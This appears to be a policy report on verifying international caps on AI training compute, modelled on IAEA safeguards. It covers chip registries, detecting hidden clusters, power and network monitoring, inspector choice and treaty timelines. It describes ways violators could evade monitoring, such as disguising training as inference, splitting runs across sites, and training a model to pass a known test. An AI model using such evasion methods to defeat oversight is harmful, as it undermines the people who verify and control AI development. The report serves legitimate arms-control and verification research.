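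A complete count of chips would also prove less than a complete count of plutonium. If all the plutonium is still in the store, nobody has made a bomb from it. But an operator could use chips for a forbidden training run and still have all of them in their racks afterwards, looking no different. Inspectors therefore have to account for how the chips have been used as well as where they are.

### How many chips a forbidden run needs

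The IAEA's significant quantity links an amount of material to one bomb. A similar figure for chips depends on the cap and on how long the violator is willing to wait. Take a chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, about the rated speed of an H100, and assume that training uses 40 per cent of that speed. In 90 days the chip performs:

**10^15 × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP**

Dividing a cap by this figure gives the number of chips that could reach it in 90 days. The power estimates below assume about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of server and cooling power.

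| Training compute | Chips needed for 90 days | Chips needed for a year | Power for the 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 32 | 8 | 45 kilowatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 80 | 450 kilowatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 800 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 8,000 | 45 megawatts |

These numbers would be lower under the MIRI agreement's timetable, which is based on each chip doing about two and a half times as much useful work. The 90-day figures would fall to about 130 chips for 10^24 and 13,000 for 10^26.

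The threshold for inspecting a site should be well below the number of chips in the table, because a violator could use several sites at once. If the aim were to make a violator hide at least ten sites for a 90-day run, inspectors would have to cover every site with more than 32 chips under a cap of 10^24, and every site with more than 3,200 under a cap of 10^26. The 32-chip threshold would bring in many universities and small companies, while the 3,200-chip threshold would leave mostly large cloud providers, AI developers and governments.

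The same arithmetic shows how complete a registry has to be. A registry that counted 99 per cent of chips would miss 15,000 to 20,000, about 50 times as many as a violator would need for a 10^24 run in 90 days. For a 10^26 run, the violator would have to collect nearly all of the missing chips and run them for five or six months.

### Finding a hidden site

IAEA inspectors can look for radiation and for uranium particles on surfaces in a secret plant. Chips leave no such traces. A large cluster needs a lot of electricity and cooling, and one drawing 45 megawatts uses roughly as much power as 35,000 American homes. But a cluster drawing 450 kilowatts would not stand out in a large office building or factory.

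Satellites can spot the construction of a large data centre, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites could distinguish an AI site from the world's tens of thousands of other data centres. They think a search may find hidden sites with more than about 50,000 chips. The later MIRI agreement treats sites with 10,000 chips as probably easy to find. A 10^26 FLOP run would need a number of chips between these two guesses if it lasted 90 days, and 8,000 chips, fewer than either guess, if it lasted a year. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory and search for buildings as a backup.

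Uranium enrichment plants can be hard to find too. A centrifuge plant uses little power relative to its importance, and Iran was building one inside a mountain at Fordow when the United States, Britain and France revealed it in 2009. To find a hidden enrichment plant or data centre, inspectors would depend heavily on purchase records, informants and intelligence. But if an informant led IAEA inspectors to an enrichment plant, they could wipe its surfaces with a cloth and have a laboratory test the cloth for traces of what the plant had been making. At a data centre they would find only general-purpose machines, which would not by themselves show what they had been used for.

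### What the chips are doing

Baker and colleagues adapted a framework that the IAEA uses and divided verification into four questions:

1. Did the developer really carry out the work it declared?
2. Does that declared work comply with the rules?
3. Are the declared chips doing anything else?
4. Does the party have other chips that it has not declared?

A violator will exploit whichever check inspectors do worst, so counting declared chips very accurately does not make up for a poor search for hidden ones.

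How many of the four questions inspectors have to answer depends on the type of limit. They must answer all four to verify a cap on training compute, but only the fourth to verify a cap on the number of chips each state may own, because that rule doesn't depend on what anyone computes. This is a good reason to make chip caps the first verified limit, although they are cruder. They would restrict weather forecasting and hospital software that used the same chips, and still allow a state to devote every permitted chip to one frontier model.

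### Krawec's comparison with 24 IAEA tools

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools the IAEA uses to evaluate states, whereas most arguments over an "IAEA for AI" compare whole institutions. Krawec takes no position on whether an AI agency should exist. She considers how technically difficult each tool would be, whether it needs international cooperation, who would want to adopt it and how soon it could start. She discusses three tools in detail to show the range.

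| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reporting by states | Companies publish more about compute, tests and outside audits | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

The IAEA's database gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and nuclear activity, and analysts keep or discard it. Krawec rates a similar database for AI highly because independent researchers could build one without permission from any government or company.

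A list of material is the basis of nuclear accounting, but Krawec gives the hardware list a low rating because no international body can make companies submit one. This obstacle is not technical, so governments could remove it by signing a treaty.

The ratings also reflect how soon somebody could start more than how well the tool would catch a cheat. A government with a secret project would not report it voluntarily, and would try to keep it out of the news. The public database could still help, because the violator would have to keep its official statements consistent with thousands of job advertisements, papers and purchases. This kind of cross-checking may be the most useful thing to copy from the IAEA, and it doesn't depend on being able to account for chips the way inspectors account for uranium.

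### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to answer their four questions. They call these layers because an inspectorate could use several at once, so a violator who got past one might be caught by another. They drew on published research and 18 interviews with experts, and the paper had not been peer reviewed. The table gives the position in mid-2025.

| Layer | What it observes | Readiness | Cost | Main weakness |
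|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code and data that a chip handles | Early versions exist; not reliable against a state | Possibly the replacement of millions of chips | Inspectors may not trust the chip's maker |
| Network monitors | Data passing between chips | Needs development | Up to one device for each chip | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use, heat and similar signals | Needs development | Sensors and secure computers to analyse the results | Large margins of error |
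| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Nearly ready | Low | A small, loyal team may keep a secret |
| Staff interviews | Employees' answers to inspectors | Nearly ready | Low | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Whatever a state can find out | In use | Paid by each state | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Security features in chips could give inspectors the clearest view. One feature lets a chip start only with approved software. Another can run an agreed test on a secret model and release only the result, so that neither side sees the other's data. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this method with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

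Running a pilot with willing partners is much easier than checking a hostile state that owns the building and perhaps the chip factory. According to Intel figures cited by Baker and colleagues, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in security technologies made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Some hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, nearly 600 times the IAEA's yearly budget for verification. The United States and China would also each have to trust chips designed in the other country.

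**Network monitors** and **physical sensors** avoid some of this because both sides could design and examine the devices together, then attach them to existing chips. The sensors would support a kind of bookkeeping that resembles the IAEA's material balance. Inspectors measure how many hours the chips were active and calculate how many of those hours the declared work explains:

**Hours explained = declared operations ÷ (operations a chip can do in an hour × expected utilisation)**

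Suppose 100,000 chips of the kind described above run for 90 days, a total of 216 million chip-hours, and the operator declares a permitted project of 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, the project would use about 194 million chip-hours, leaving 22 million, a tenth of the total, unexplained. The operator may have run the project at 36 per cent utilisation, which would account for all the chip-hours, or it may have hidden a second project of about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

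Inspectors can count chips without measurement error, but any measurement of how much the chips were used will include some. The unexplained computation is 31 times MIRI's cap but less than a third of a training run of 10^26 operations. As with plutonium, the same percentage error hides more at a larger site. Outdoor temperature can also affect the calculation. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent over the day as the temperature changed.

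Inspectors could check the declared work itself by repeating randomly chosen parts of it on secure computers and comparing the results. Ordinary computer arithmetic complicates this, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. Inspectors would have to either accept approximate matches, which leaves some room for deception, or require methods that give identical results, which Baker and colleagues think is feasible for inference. Both governments would also have to trust the secure computers with a developer's most valuable secrets.

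The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. The published contributor lists have 287 names for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and they probably omit many who built and ran the data centres. A project on that scale would be difficult to keep secret. But a government could choose its staff carefully and tell each of them very little. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people may need to know.

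Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent, but some of them could fail together. A small team whose members were willing to lie could defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower programme. The network monitors and the sensors both need secure computers to analyse what they record. Six layers are better than one, but multiplying their separate chances of failure could understate the risk that a violation goes undetected.

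The paper also sets its scope at thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and suggests that a practical system might start at hundreds of thousands. A 10^26 FLOP training run meets the lower threshold, but a 10^24 FLOP run on 320 chips falls below it, so this design would not verify MIRI's limit even if it worked completely.

### What inspectors could do before the technology is ready

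Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an early start because physical access can often replace missing technology. An inspector who can enter a data centre, count the chips and install a camera does not need a chip that reports its own location. Their 2024 estimates show what governments would gain by allowing inspectors in.

| Mechanism | Time to prepare | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | Less than 1 year | Owners' records |
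| Counting chips on site | Less than 1 year | Entry to data centres |
| Joint monitoring of entrances and perimeters | Less than 2 years | Permanent equipment or staff at the site |
| Comparing power use with known, approved work | Less than 2 years | Temporary access to the operator's code |
| Secure processor attached to existing chips | 1–3 years | Temporary access to the chips |
| Remote checks of a chip's location | 2–4 years | None at the site, if the chip is secure |
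| New chips with stronger security | 2–5 years | A say in design and manufacture |

The first three of these would show where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between chips to check what they do without reading any code. A data centre would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128. The chips in a group could exchange data quickly, but the links to the outside would be too slow for several groups to train one large model together, though still fast enough to send text answers to users. Inspectors could check the cables and switches by eye and leave cameras to watch them.

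Whether this is enough again depends on the cap. At the speed assumed above, a group of 128 chips would take more than 60 years to reach 10^26 FLOP but about seven and a half months to reach 10^24. Under MIRI's cap, the groups would have to be much smaller, or inspectors would need a second method. The limits would also obstruct some permitted work, such as generating video, which involves sending far more data than generating text does.

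Another method gives inspectors temporary access to the code so that later checks can be less intrusive. Inspectors watch the operator run an approved model and record how much power the chips use. Afterwards they monitor only the power, and ask questions if the pattern changes. Researchers have identified different kinds of computing work this way, but nobody in their tests was trying to deceive them. A state could alter a forbidden run to imitate an approved one, though it would take longer. In Scher and Thiergart's example, slowing training to the activity level of ordinary inference would only double its length.

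The attached processor would sit beside an AI chip in a case that showed or resisted tampering, and could record the chip's work or control its connections. Developers could add it to existing servers, and both sides could examine it more easily than an AI chip because it would be simpler. But somebody still has to design it, manufacture it in large numbers and convince two rival governments that it contains nothing harmful.

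If all these methods fail, inspectors can still verify that a chip is switched off, because a switched-off chip uses no power. Switching off chips to enforce a training cap would also stop permitted uses, so it is more plausible as a short emergency measure while inspectors investigate a particular site.

### Features with no nuclear counterpart

A government that diverts a little plutonium at each of ten plants must eventually bring it together to build a bomb, but chips used for **distributed training** can stay where they are and exchange data over a network. Google trained its largest first-generation Gemini model across several data centres, though these were big sites with excellent connections. Researchers are reducing how much data separate sites must exchange. If they succeed at large scale, a threshold based on the size of one site will be much less useful, and inspectors will have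 to add up all the chips under the same owner or government. Baker and colleagues admit that training across thousands of consumer devices would defeat the verification layers that monitor AI chips. Such training would also involve many people, any of whom might reveal it.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell training from use. A model attempts many tasks, and its developers adjust its weights to favour the attempts that score well. The model spends much of the computing time generating answers, as it does for customers, so power sensors may detect little difference. The machines that generate the answers also need less communication than those in a conventional training run, which weakens the case for limiting connections. The MIRI agreement's separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training would be especially hard to check, since 32 chips could reach it in 90 days.

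A training cap does not cover inference, which creates a similar problem on a much larger scale. Companies need huge numbers of chips to answer users' questions, and could switch those chips to training without altering the building. The closest nuclear comparison is an enrichment plant, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, although bomb material leaves particles behind and a chip's memory can be cleared. Some uses of AI may be beyond inspectors' reach. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) warns that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons would face severe political difficulties.

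The greatest difference from nuclear material may be that anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them. A stolen kilogram of plutonium is missing from the store and gives the thief only one kilogram, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place and produces a copy that can be copied again. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on many phones. A complete account of every chip would not reveal the copy, and the recipient could use it without a large training run.

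Scher and Thiergart would try to keep the weights of dangerous models inside a few closely guarded data centres. They think protection that could stop the most capable governments could take many years to develop. In 2024 Belfield reported that no AI company met even the third of RAND's five security levels, the one meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Inspectors add to the risk of theft, because an AI inspector who needs to examine code or weights might be able to copy them, whereas a nuclear inspector can weigh plutonium without taking any.

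Most of these features matter less if states adopt a limit before anyone has trained the systems they fear. Distributed training matters just as much, because a violator could use it to train the first such system.

### Tests that could settle the question

Governments and companies could test much of what is in dispute. Harack argues that early research could make later agreements cheaper and less risky for national security. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilot programmes, then having outside experts try hard to defeat the methods, and only then manufacturing on a large scale. In 2024 funders granted $4.1 million for research on devices that could be attached to AI chips, about what the IAEA spends on verification in a week. Another $2 million to $10 million for work on hardware was announced in 2025.

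A stocktaking trial could try to find every chip of a single type produced in one year. Supporters of a 10^26 cap could tolerate a few thousand missing chips. For a 10^24 cap, even a few hundred would be too many, so the trial would have to find more than 99.98 per cent of 1.5 million chips.

In a **search trial**, a participating government would set up clusters of about 300, 3,000 and 30,000 chips at secret locations on its own territory. A team from other countries would look for them using satellite images, electricity records and sales data. The result would replace current guesses about how large a site must be before it becomes hard to hide.

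A blind test of computing work would address the hardest problem. A data centre would run its normal mix of jobs, and in some weeks a separate team would add an undeclared training run and try to disguise it. Inspectors would look for these runs using only the instruments and access that a treaty might allow, and would have to report how many they missed and how often they accused an honest operator. The test should include reinforcement learning and training split between sites, because a method that recognises only today's conventional runs could soon be useless.

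American and Chinese experts would also have to test the monitoring devices by trying to falsify their readings and to use them to steal a model. Each government would want to know that its rival could do neither.

These trials could show that some limits can be verified and others can't. If inspectors reliably found groups of 30,000 chips and the runs on them but missed groups of 300, states could verify a cap near 10^26 FLOP but not MIRI's. If inspectors could find the chips but not tell what they were computing, states could still cap how many each of them owned.

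## Who should inspect: international staff or the other side's inspectors

American and Chinese experts could agree that a monitoring device works while their governments disagree about who should read it. The US government may believe a report on a Chinese data centre only if Americans helped write it, and the Chinese government will feel the same about reports on American sites. Brazil or India would have little reason to accept either report. An American AI company would probably rather show its code to an international official than to a Chinese one.

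In past treaties, the choice of inspectors mostly depended on the number of parties. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms control agreements. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. In treaties with more members, an international organisation supplied the inspectors 47 per cent of the time. Two states that inspect each other need only two sets of inspections, but 20 states would need 380 (20 × 19). The paper therefore recommends a new inspectorate for any AI treaty with many members. Its figures show what states found practical, but they are little evidence of which inspectors caught more violations.

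### The transparency-security trade-off

Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see things that would help an enemy. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency-security trade-off and argue that it has prevented more arms control agreements than the fear of cheating alone. They show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, two states could always find a level of inspection that made a deal worthwhile for both, however tempting it was to cheat.

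Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. The first state will keep to the deal if:

**chance of being found out × value lost if the deal ends ≥ expected gain from arming − cost of arming**

Suppose the right-hand side is half the value of the deal, so the chance of being found out must be at least 50 per cent. In the model, a successful attempt to arm becomes visible at once. If an attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, inspectors need to catch only 37.5 per cent of the attempts that fail (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5). But a government could keep a successful AI training run secret, and inspectors would then have to catch at least 50 per cent of all attempts.

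This sets a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, beyond which the monitoring state would learn so much that it would gain more by using the information than by keeping the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no inspection agreement can satisfy both sides.

The choice of inspector can affect both how much access the host can safely allow and how much the monitoring state needs to be reassured. Coe and Vaynman assume that the monitoring state learns whatever its inspectors learn. A neutral inspector who reported only whether the host was complying would let the host safely allow more access. But if the monitoring state doubted the report, the extra access would do little to reassure it.

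### What a data centre could give away

According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is severe when forbidden work is quick, easy to hide, similar to permitted work and done where other secrets are kept. Large AI data centres are hard to hide, but they meet most of the other conditions.

Training methods can leak even if nobody copies a model's weights, because an engineer could remember which data a developer used or how it solved a technical problem. The same building may process hospital records, bank transactions and the messages of foreign customers, which the operator has often promised to keep private. If it also does military work, even knowing its location and power supply could help an enemy plan an attack.

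These risks depend on what the limit covers. Governments might accept a rival's inspectors under a cap on how many chips each state owns, because the inspectors could count the chips without seeing any code. Checking a cap on training compute requires evidence that is much more likely to reveal secrets.

Inspectors may also have secrets to protect. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, adds that a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass the test while defeating its purpose.

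### UNSCOM and American intelligence

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles from 1991 to 1998. It was an international body, but governments lent it many of its inspectors because the UN did not have enough weapons experts of its own. Governments also supplied intelligence and equipment.

Iraq claimed that the UN inspectors were spying. In January 1999, a month after they left, American officials told reporters that American spies had worked under cover in their teams. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA infiltrated the teams and is said to have used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The United States was then trying to bring down Saddam Hussein's government.

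Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to places linked to Saddam's personal safety, such as his palaces and the Special Security Organization. That office both hid weapons programmes and protected him, so inspectors could not investigate the hiding without also learning how he was protected. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

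Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have opened every site and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is probably too strong. Iraq had lied to inspectors for years and planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and some American officials wanted a new government in Baghdad whatever the inspectors found. But the case does show that inspectors' UN status gives a host little protection if they work for a hostile government.

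The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission in December 1999. Its inspectors were UN employees, and its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give it intelligence but would get none in return. An AI agency would need both rules from the start.

### How the IAEA protects secrets

The IAEA's Statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets, and the agency's standard safeguards agreement limits sensitive information to officials who need it. A state can also ask inspectors to study especially sensitive plant designs on its own premises, so the documents never go to the agency's headquarters. An AI agreement could treat source code the same way.

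Despite the rules, Iran has repeatedly accused the IAEA of passing secrets to its enemies. The agency's confidential reports on Iran tend to reach news agencies soon after the governments on its Board receive them, so staff rules offer little protection once information reaches members. An AI inspectorate could send members a finding and withhold the supporting details, but members would then have to trust its judgment more.

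The IAEA faces the opposite problem when states give it intelligence. From 2005, the United States and other governments gave the agency documents about suspected Iranian work on warheads, but for years they would not let it give Iran copies of many of them. Iran called the documents forgeries, and the inspectors had to ask it to explain evidence they could not fully show. An AI agency that learned of a hidden cluster from American intelligence could face the same problem with China.

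Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, argues that an inspectorate's credibility comes from expertise, strict procedures and a highly international staff. He thinks the IAEA largely has these qualities, and notes that hardly anyone doubted its main findings on Iran, even while the country was being bombed. The United States and Israel still disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. It is far easier for international staff to establish how much uranium a country has enriched than what its leaders intend.

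### Information barriers for warheads

Nuclear inspectors have had some success measuring objects without learning how they work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under the INF Treaty used neutron detectors to tell whether a closed canister held a permitted missile or a banned one. The banned SS-20 carried three warheads and the permitted SS-25 only one, so their radiation differed.

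More precise detectors can identify the material in a warhead, but their readings can also reveal details of its design. An **information barrier** is a computer placed between the detector and the inspector. It checks the reading against a rule both sides have agreed on, then shows only a green or red light. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such a system for plutonium from dismantled weapons. It would have confirmed that a sealed container held more than an agreed amount of plutonium suitable for weapons. The three parties never put the system into regular use.

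The difficulty was that both sides had to trust the box. If the host built it, the inspectors might suspect a hidden switch that always produced a green light, and if the inspectors built it, the host might suspect a hidden memory. One answer is to make several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. British and Norwegian experts tried another approach, working together from 2007 to design a simple barrier, although Norway has no nuclear weapons and is not allowed to learn how to make them.

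An inspector who sees an unexpected door can ask what is behind it, while an information barrier reports only what it was designed to report. This flexibility matters more for AI, because no detector can identify a dangerous model the way a neutron counter can identify a type of missile.

### Managed access to a data centre

Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host cover its secrets and even log off its computers. Because that could hide a violation at a data centre, an AI treaty would need a stricter order of events:

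1. Inspectors secure the exits and start recording power use and network traffic before the host changes anything.
2. The operator saves a sealed record of what the chips are doing, which stays on the site.
3. The host covers screens and documents and takes customers' data out of view.
4. Inspectors count the chips and examine some that they choose at random.
5. If a question remains, the two sides agree on a narrower check of the sealed record.

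Military sites would need more protection, and the MIRI agreement would replace some physical access there with automatic checks. Harack, who led a 2025 report on verification, suggests going further by putting the chips in a shipping container. Both sides would inspect and seal it at a joint facility, and the host would then move it to a secret location while sensors inside kept reporting. He calls the idea speculative, partly because a rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and work out the container's position from when the sensors reacted.

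Two governments could arrange managed access without an agency by writing the procedure into a treaty and letting a joint commission settle complaints about what the host covered during inspections. But the commission would have only two members, so it could not overrule a host that covered too much.

### Equipment that both sides build

A monitoring device raises the same suspicions as the warhead box. Harack explains that the two sides cannot take turns testing it, because whoever had it last could have altered it. They would need a shared workshop where engineers from both sides examined each device and neither side could remove it alone.

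Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a design that needs less trust. It relies on **hashes**, short numbers computed from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data. The system would work like this:

1. Every cable between the AI cluster and the outside world passes through the device, which computes a hash of each message.
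2. The operator keeps the messages, and the inspectors receive only the hashes.
3. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of the signal going to the inspectors, so it can check that nothing else is leaving.
4. The device also rewrites parts of each message's addressing and timing in which the operator could hide information. Both sides contribute to the random numbers it uses for this, so neither can choose them.
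5. Later the inspectors pick some hashes, and the operator must produce the matching messages for checking in a secure facility.

If the operator had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999^3,200), however much data the centre handled.

The device is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of a forbidden training run out unnoticed, though it would not prevent the run itself. It works only if guards also make sure that nobody lays a secret cable or carries out a disk. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, so governments could soon find out whether it works. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, on MIRI's website, also describes a design that needs no chips trusted by both sides.

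This kind of equipment does not require an agency or, at first, a treaty. If states used it to verify a limit, a joint commission could approve repairs and new versions. Other countries would learn nothing from it unless the two powers gave them the hashes and let them see the later checks.

### A room from which only a yes or no leaves

The matching messages would still contain secrets, so somebody has to check them without telling the rival what they say. Harack proposes a neutral data centre for this. A third country could host it, both sides would inspect and guard it, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. The inspected side would bring its records, and the other side would bring its tests. The computers would first compare the records with the earlier hashes, then run the tests and release only the result.

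Software has an advantage over human inspectors because both sides can read the code in advance and wipe the computer's memory afterwards. But people may notice things that the software misses. Harack would therefore let human assessors examine a disputed record and report only a yes or no. The assessors might then be barred from working for any government or important AI company for some years. In extreme cases they might have to live in isolation for years, though he thinks this would rarely be workable. As a milder precedent, Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine source code in controlled rooms.

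Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if there are enough of them. Twenty well-chosen questions can distinguish among more than a million possibilities (2^20 = 1,048,576), so the two sides would have to limit the number of questions as well as the form of the answers.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes an enclave, a protected area inside a chip that could do some of this without a separate building. The chip produces a signed report on the software it has loaded, and each participant checks the report before sending any data, so nobody has to trust a central verification service. But the signature depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer put into the chip, so China would still have to trust an American company such as Intel or AMD. Harack considers such technology good enough for commercial models but not for resisting a determined attack by the United States or China.

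A neutral room needs a host and a manager whom both sides accept. If only two powers were involved, a third state could host the room and a joint commission could manage it. Once several countries wanted to bring cases, an agency would be a more practical manager than a joint commission because it could apply the same rules to all of them.

### Mixed inspection teams

Under the arrangement between Brazil and Argentina, inspectors from the neighbouring country and from the IAEA inspect the same plants and draw separate conclusions. A similar arrangement for a Chinese data centre could include American inspectors, whom Washington would trust, and international staff, who would report to everyone else.

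Members of a joint inspection team could have different access. American inspectors could count chips, examine seals and watch the exits. International staff could handle the records that revealed more about the work, and American experts could help design the international staff's tests without seeing the detailed results. Each group would write its own report, so if the reports differed, other governments would at least know what the dispute was about.

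This arrangement needs both an agreement between the two powers and an organisation, either a new agency or an existing body with a new mandate. It also brings back the UNSCOM problem, because some of the American inspectors might be intelligence officers. The host can manage that risk more easily when it knows which government the inspectors work for and can keep them away from the most sensitive records. UNSCOM's spies were harder to guard against because they appeared to work for the UN.

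Mixed teams are probably the best compromise for a limit that starts with two powers and later gains members, but the United States would still have to accept the international staff's word on the most important evidence.

### Hiring people who could work for the laboratories

An inspectorate would compete for staff with the companies it inspected. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say, without giving a source, that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior engineers in frontier AI earn $500,000 to $3 million. If these figures are roughly right, the engineers earn about 4 to 40 times as much.

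Most inspectors would not need to be such engineers, because technicians can learn to count chips and check seals, much as the IAEA trains people to use its equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes physical inspection as usable now but labour-intensive. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people, so keeping two inspectors on duty at each of ten data centres would require about 100, roughly as many as the OPCW has worldwide.

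The agency would also need a small group of specialists who could recognise a disguised training run. Twenty of them at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, about a tenth of what the IAEA spends on verification. Governments could afford that, but they might object to paying an inspector several times as much as the head of the agency.

Borrowing staff would be cheaper, but engineers on loan from a company might return to it with a competitor's secrets, and those on loan from a government could repeat the trouble in Iraq. A ban on joining an AI company afterwards would reduce the first risk but make the job less attractive. The OPCW already loses experienced people because of its seven-year limit on employment, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. A longer limit, combined with regular training to keep up with fast-changing technology, might suit an AI agency better.

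Governments also pay less than the laboratories, so using national inspectors would not solve the pay problem. But a government can use people who already work for its intelligence services or research institutes, and it doesn't have to persuade the other side that they are neutral. Brundage hopes AI systems could eventually do some of the auditing, but both sides would then have to agree on whose AI system to trust.

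### A joint trial at one data centre

A trial between rivals has a precedent from July 1989, when American scientists measured the radiation from a nuclear warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. A private American environmental group had arranged the visit with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The detector identified the plutonium and uranium inside the warhead, and the readings also showed why governments worry about revealing warhead designs.

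*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using checks on exported AI chips to test methods for later AI agreements, such as having an auditor direct a live video tour of a data centre. These checks could provide some practice, but they mostly let the exporting country examine its customers, so they would not show whether the United States would accept the same treatment from China.

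A better trial would also compare the two kinds of inspectors during the blind test for disguised training runs. American and Chinese inspectors would look for the runs in some weeks and international staff in others, using the same equipment, at a commercial data centre with a few thousand chips and no military work. The organisers would also plant harmless false secrets, such as an invented training method. After each visit, another group would try to reconstruct those secrets from everything the inspectors recorded or remembered.

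The results would show how many violations each team found and how much secret information it took out. If the national inspectors found far more violations without taking out many secrets, that would favour a treaty with mutual inspections. If the international staff did about as well and both governments accepted their results, the case for an agency would look much stronger. If checks in a secure room caught most violations and revealed almost nothing secret, the nationality of the inspectors would matter less.

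Little would be at stake in a first trial, so both governments might accept findings that they would reject in a real dispute. They should repeat the trial at a working data centre in each country, with companies that have real secrets to protect.

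## How quickly each form can start and change its limits

American and Chinese experts could probably arrange a joint trial within months, but a treaty giving inspectors a right of entry would take longer. AI would keep changing during the talks and after the treaty took effect. Both an agency and a two-power treaty would therefore need ways to start early and to revise the cap.

### From first proposal to entry into force

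Governments usually negotiate and sign a treaty, then ratify it, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force once enough governments have ratified it.

| Agreement | First formal proposal | Signed or adopted | In force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | April 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 1 year 10 months |
| IAEA Statute | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
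| Montreal Protocol | April 1983 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 5 years 8 months |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6 years 6 months |
| NPT | October 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 11 years 5 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1972 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 25 years 1 month |

The starting dates are debatable. The NPT total here runs from an Irish proposal at the UN, and counting from the first full American draft, in August 1965, would cut it to four years and seven months. But even with generously late starting dates, only New START took less than three years.

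New START had only two parties, and it replaced a treaty whose definitions and inspection methods both already knew. An American–Chinese AI treaty would also have only two parties, but it would have no familiar definitions or inspection methods to build on. An agreement with many members would look more like the Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed 65 ratifications and rules for inspecting a civilian industry worldwide.

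The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Negotiators might agree on the first day to cap runs at the size of the largest existing one, but then take 22 months to bring the agreement into effect, as with New START. If the growth continued, the largest runs would by then be about 19 times the cap (5^(22/12) ≈ 19). Negotiators would do better to settle the cap last, or to freeze the size of new runs while they talk.

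Governments can move much faster when they want to. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the partial nuclear test ban in less than two weeks, and it was in force by October. But the three governments had been discussing a ban since 1958, and they saved time by leaving out underground tests. A serious AI accident might produce a treaty just as quickly, with similar gaps if nobody had worked out the difficult parts beforehand.

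### Starting before ratification

Under **provisional application**, states carry out some or all of a treaty before it formally binds them. Syria did this when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of force. The convention would not bind Syria until 14 October, but the government agreed to apply it at once, and inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October. Members of the main world trade agreement of 1947 applied it provisionally for 47 years.

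A state can normally end its provisional application of a treaty by announcing that it does not intend to join. Until it joins, its government can apply only those terms that its existing law allows. An American president could probably order officials to exchange data with China before the Senate voted, but might need an act of Congress to stop a private company from training a model.

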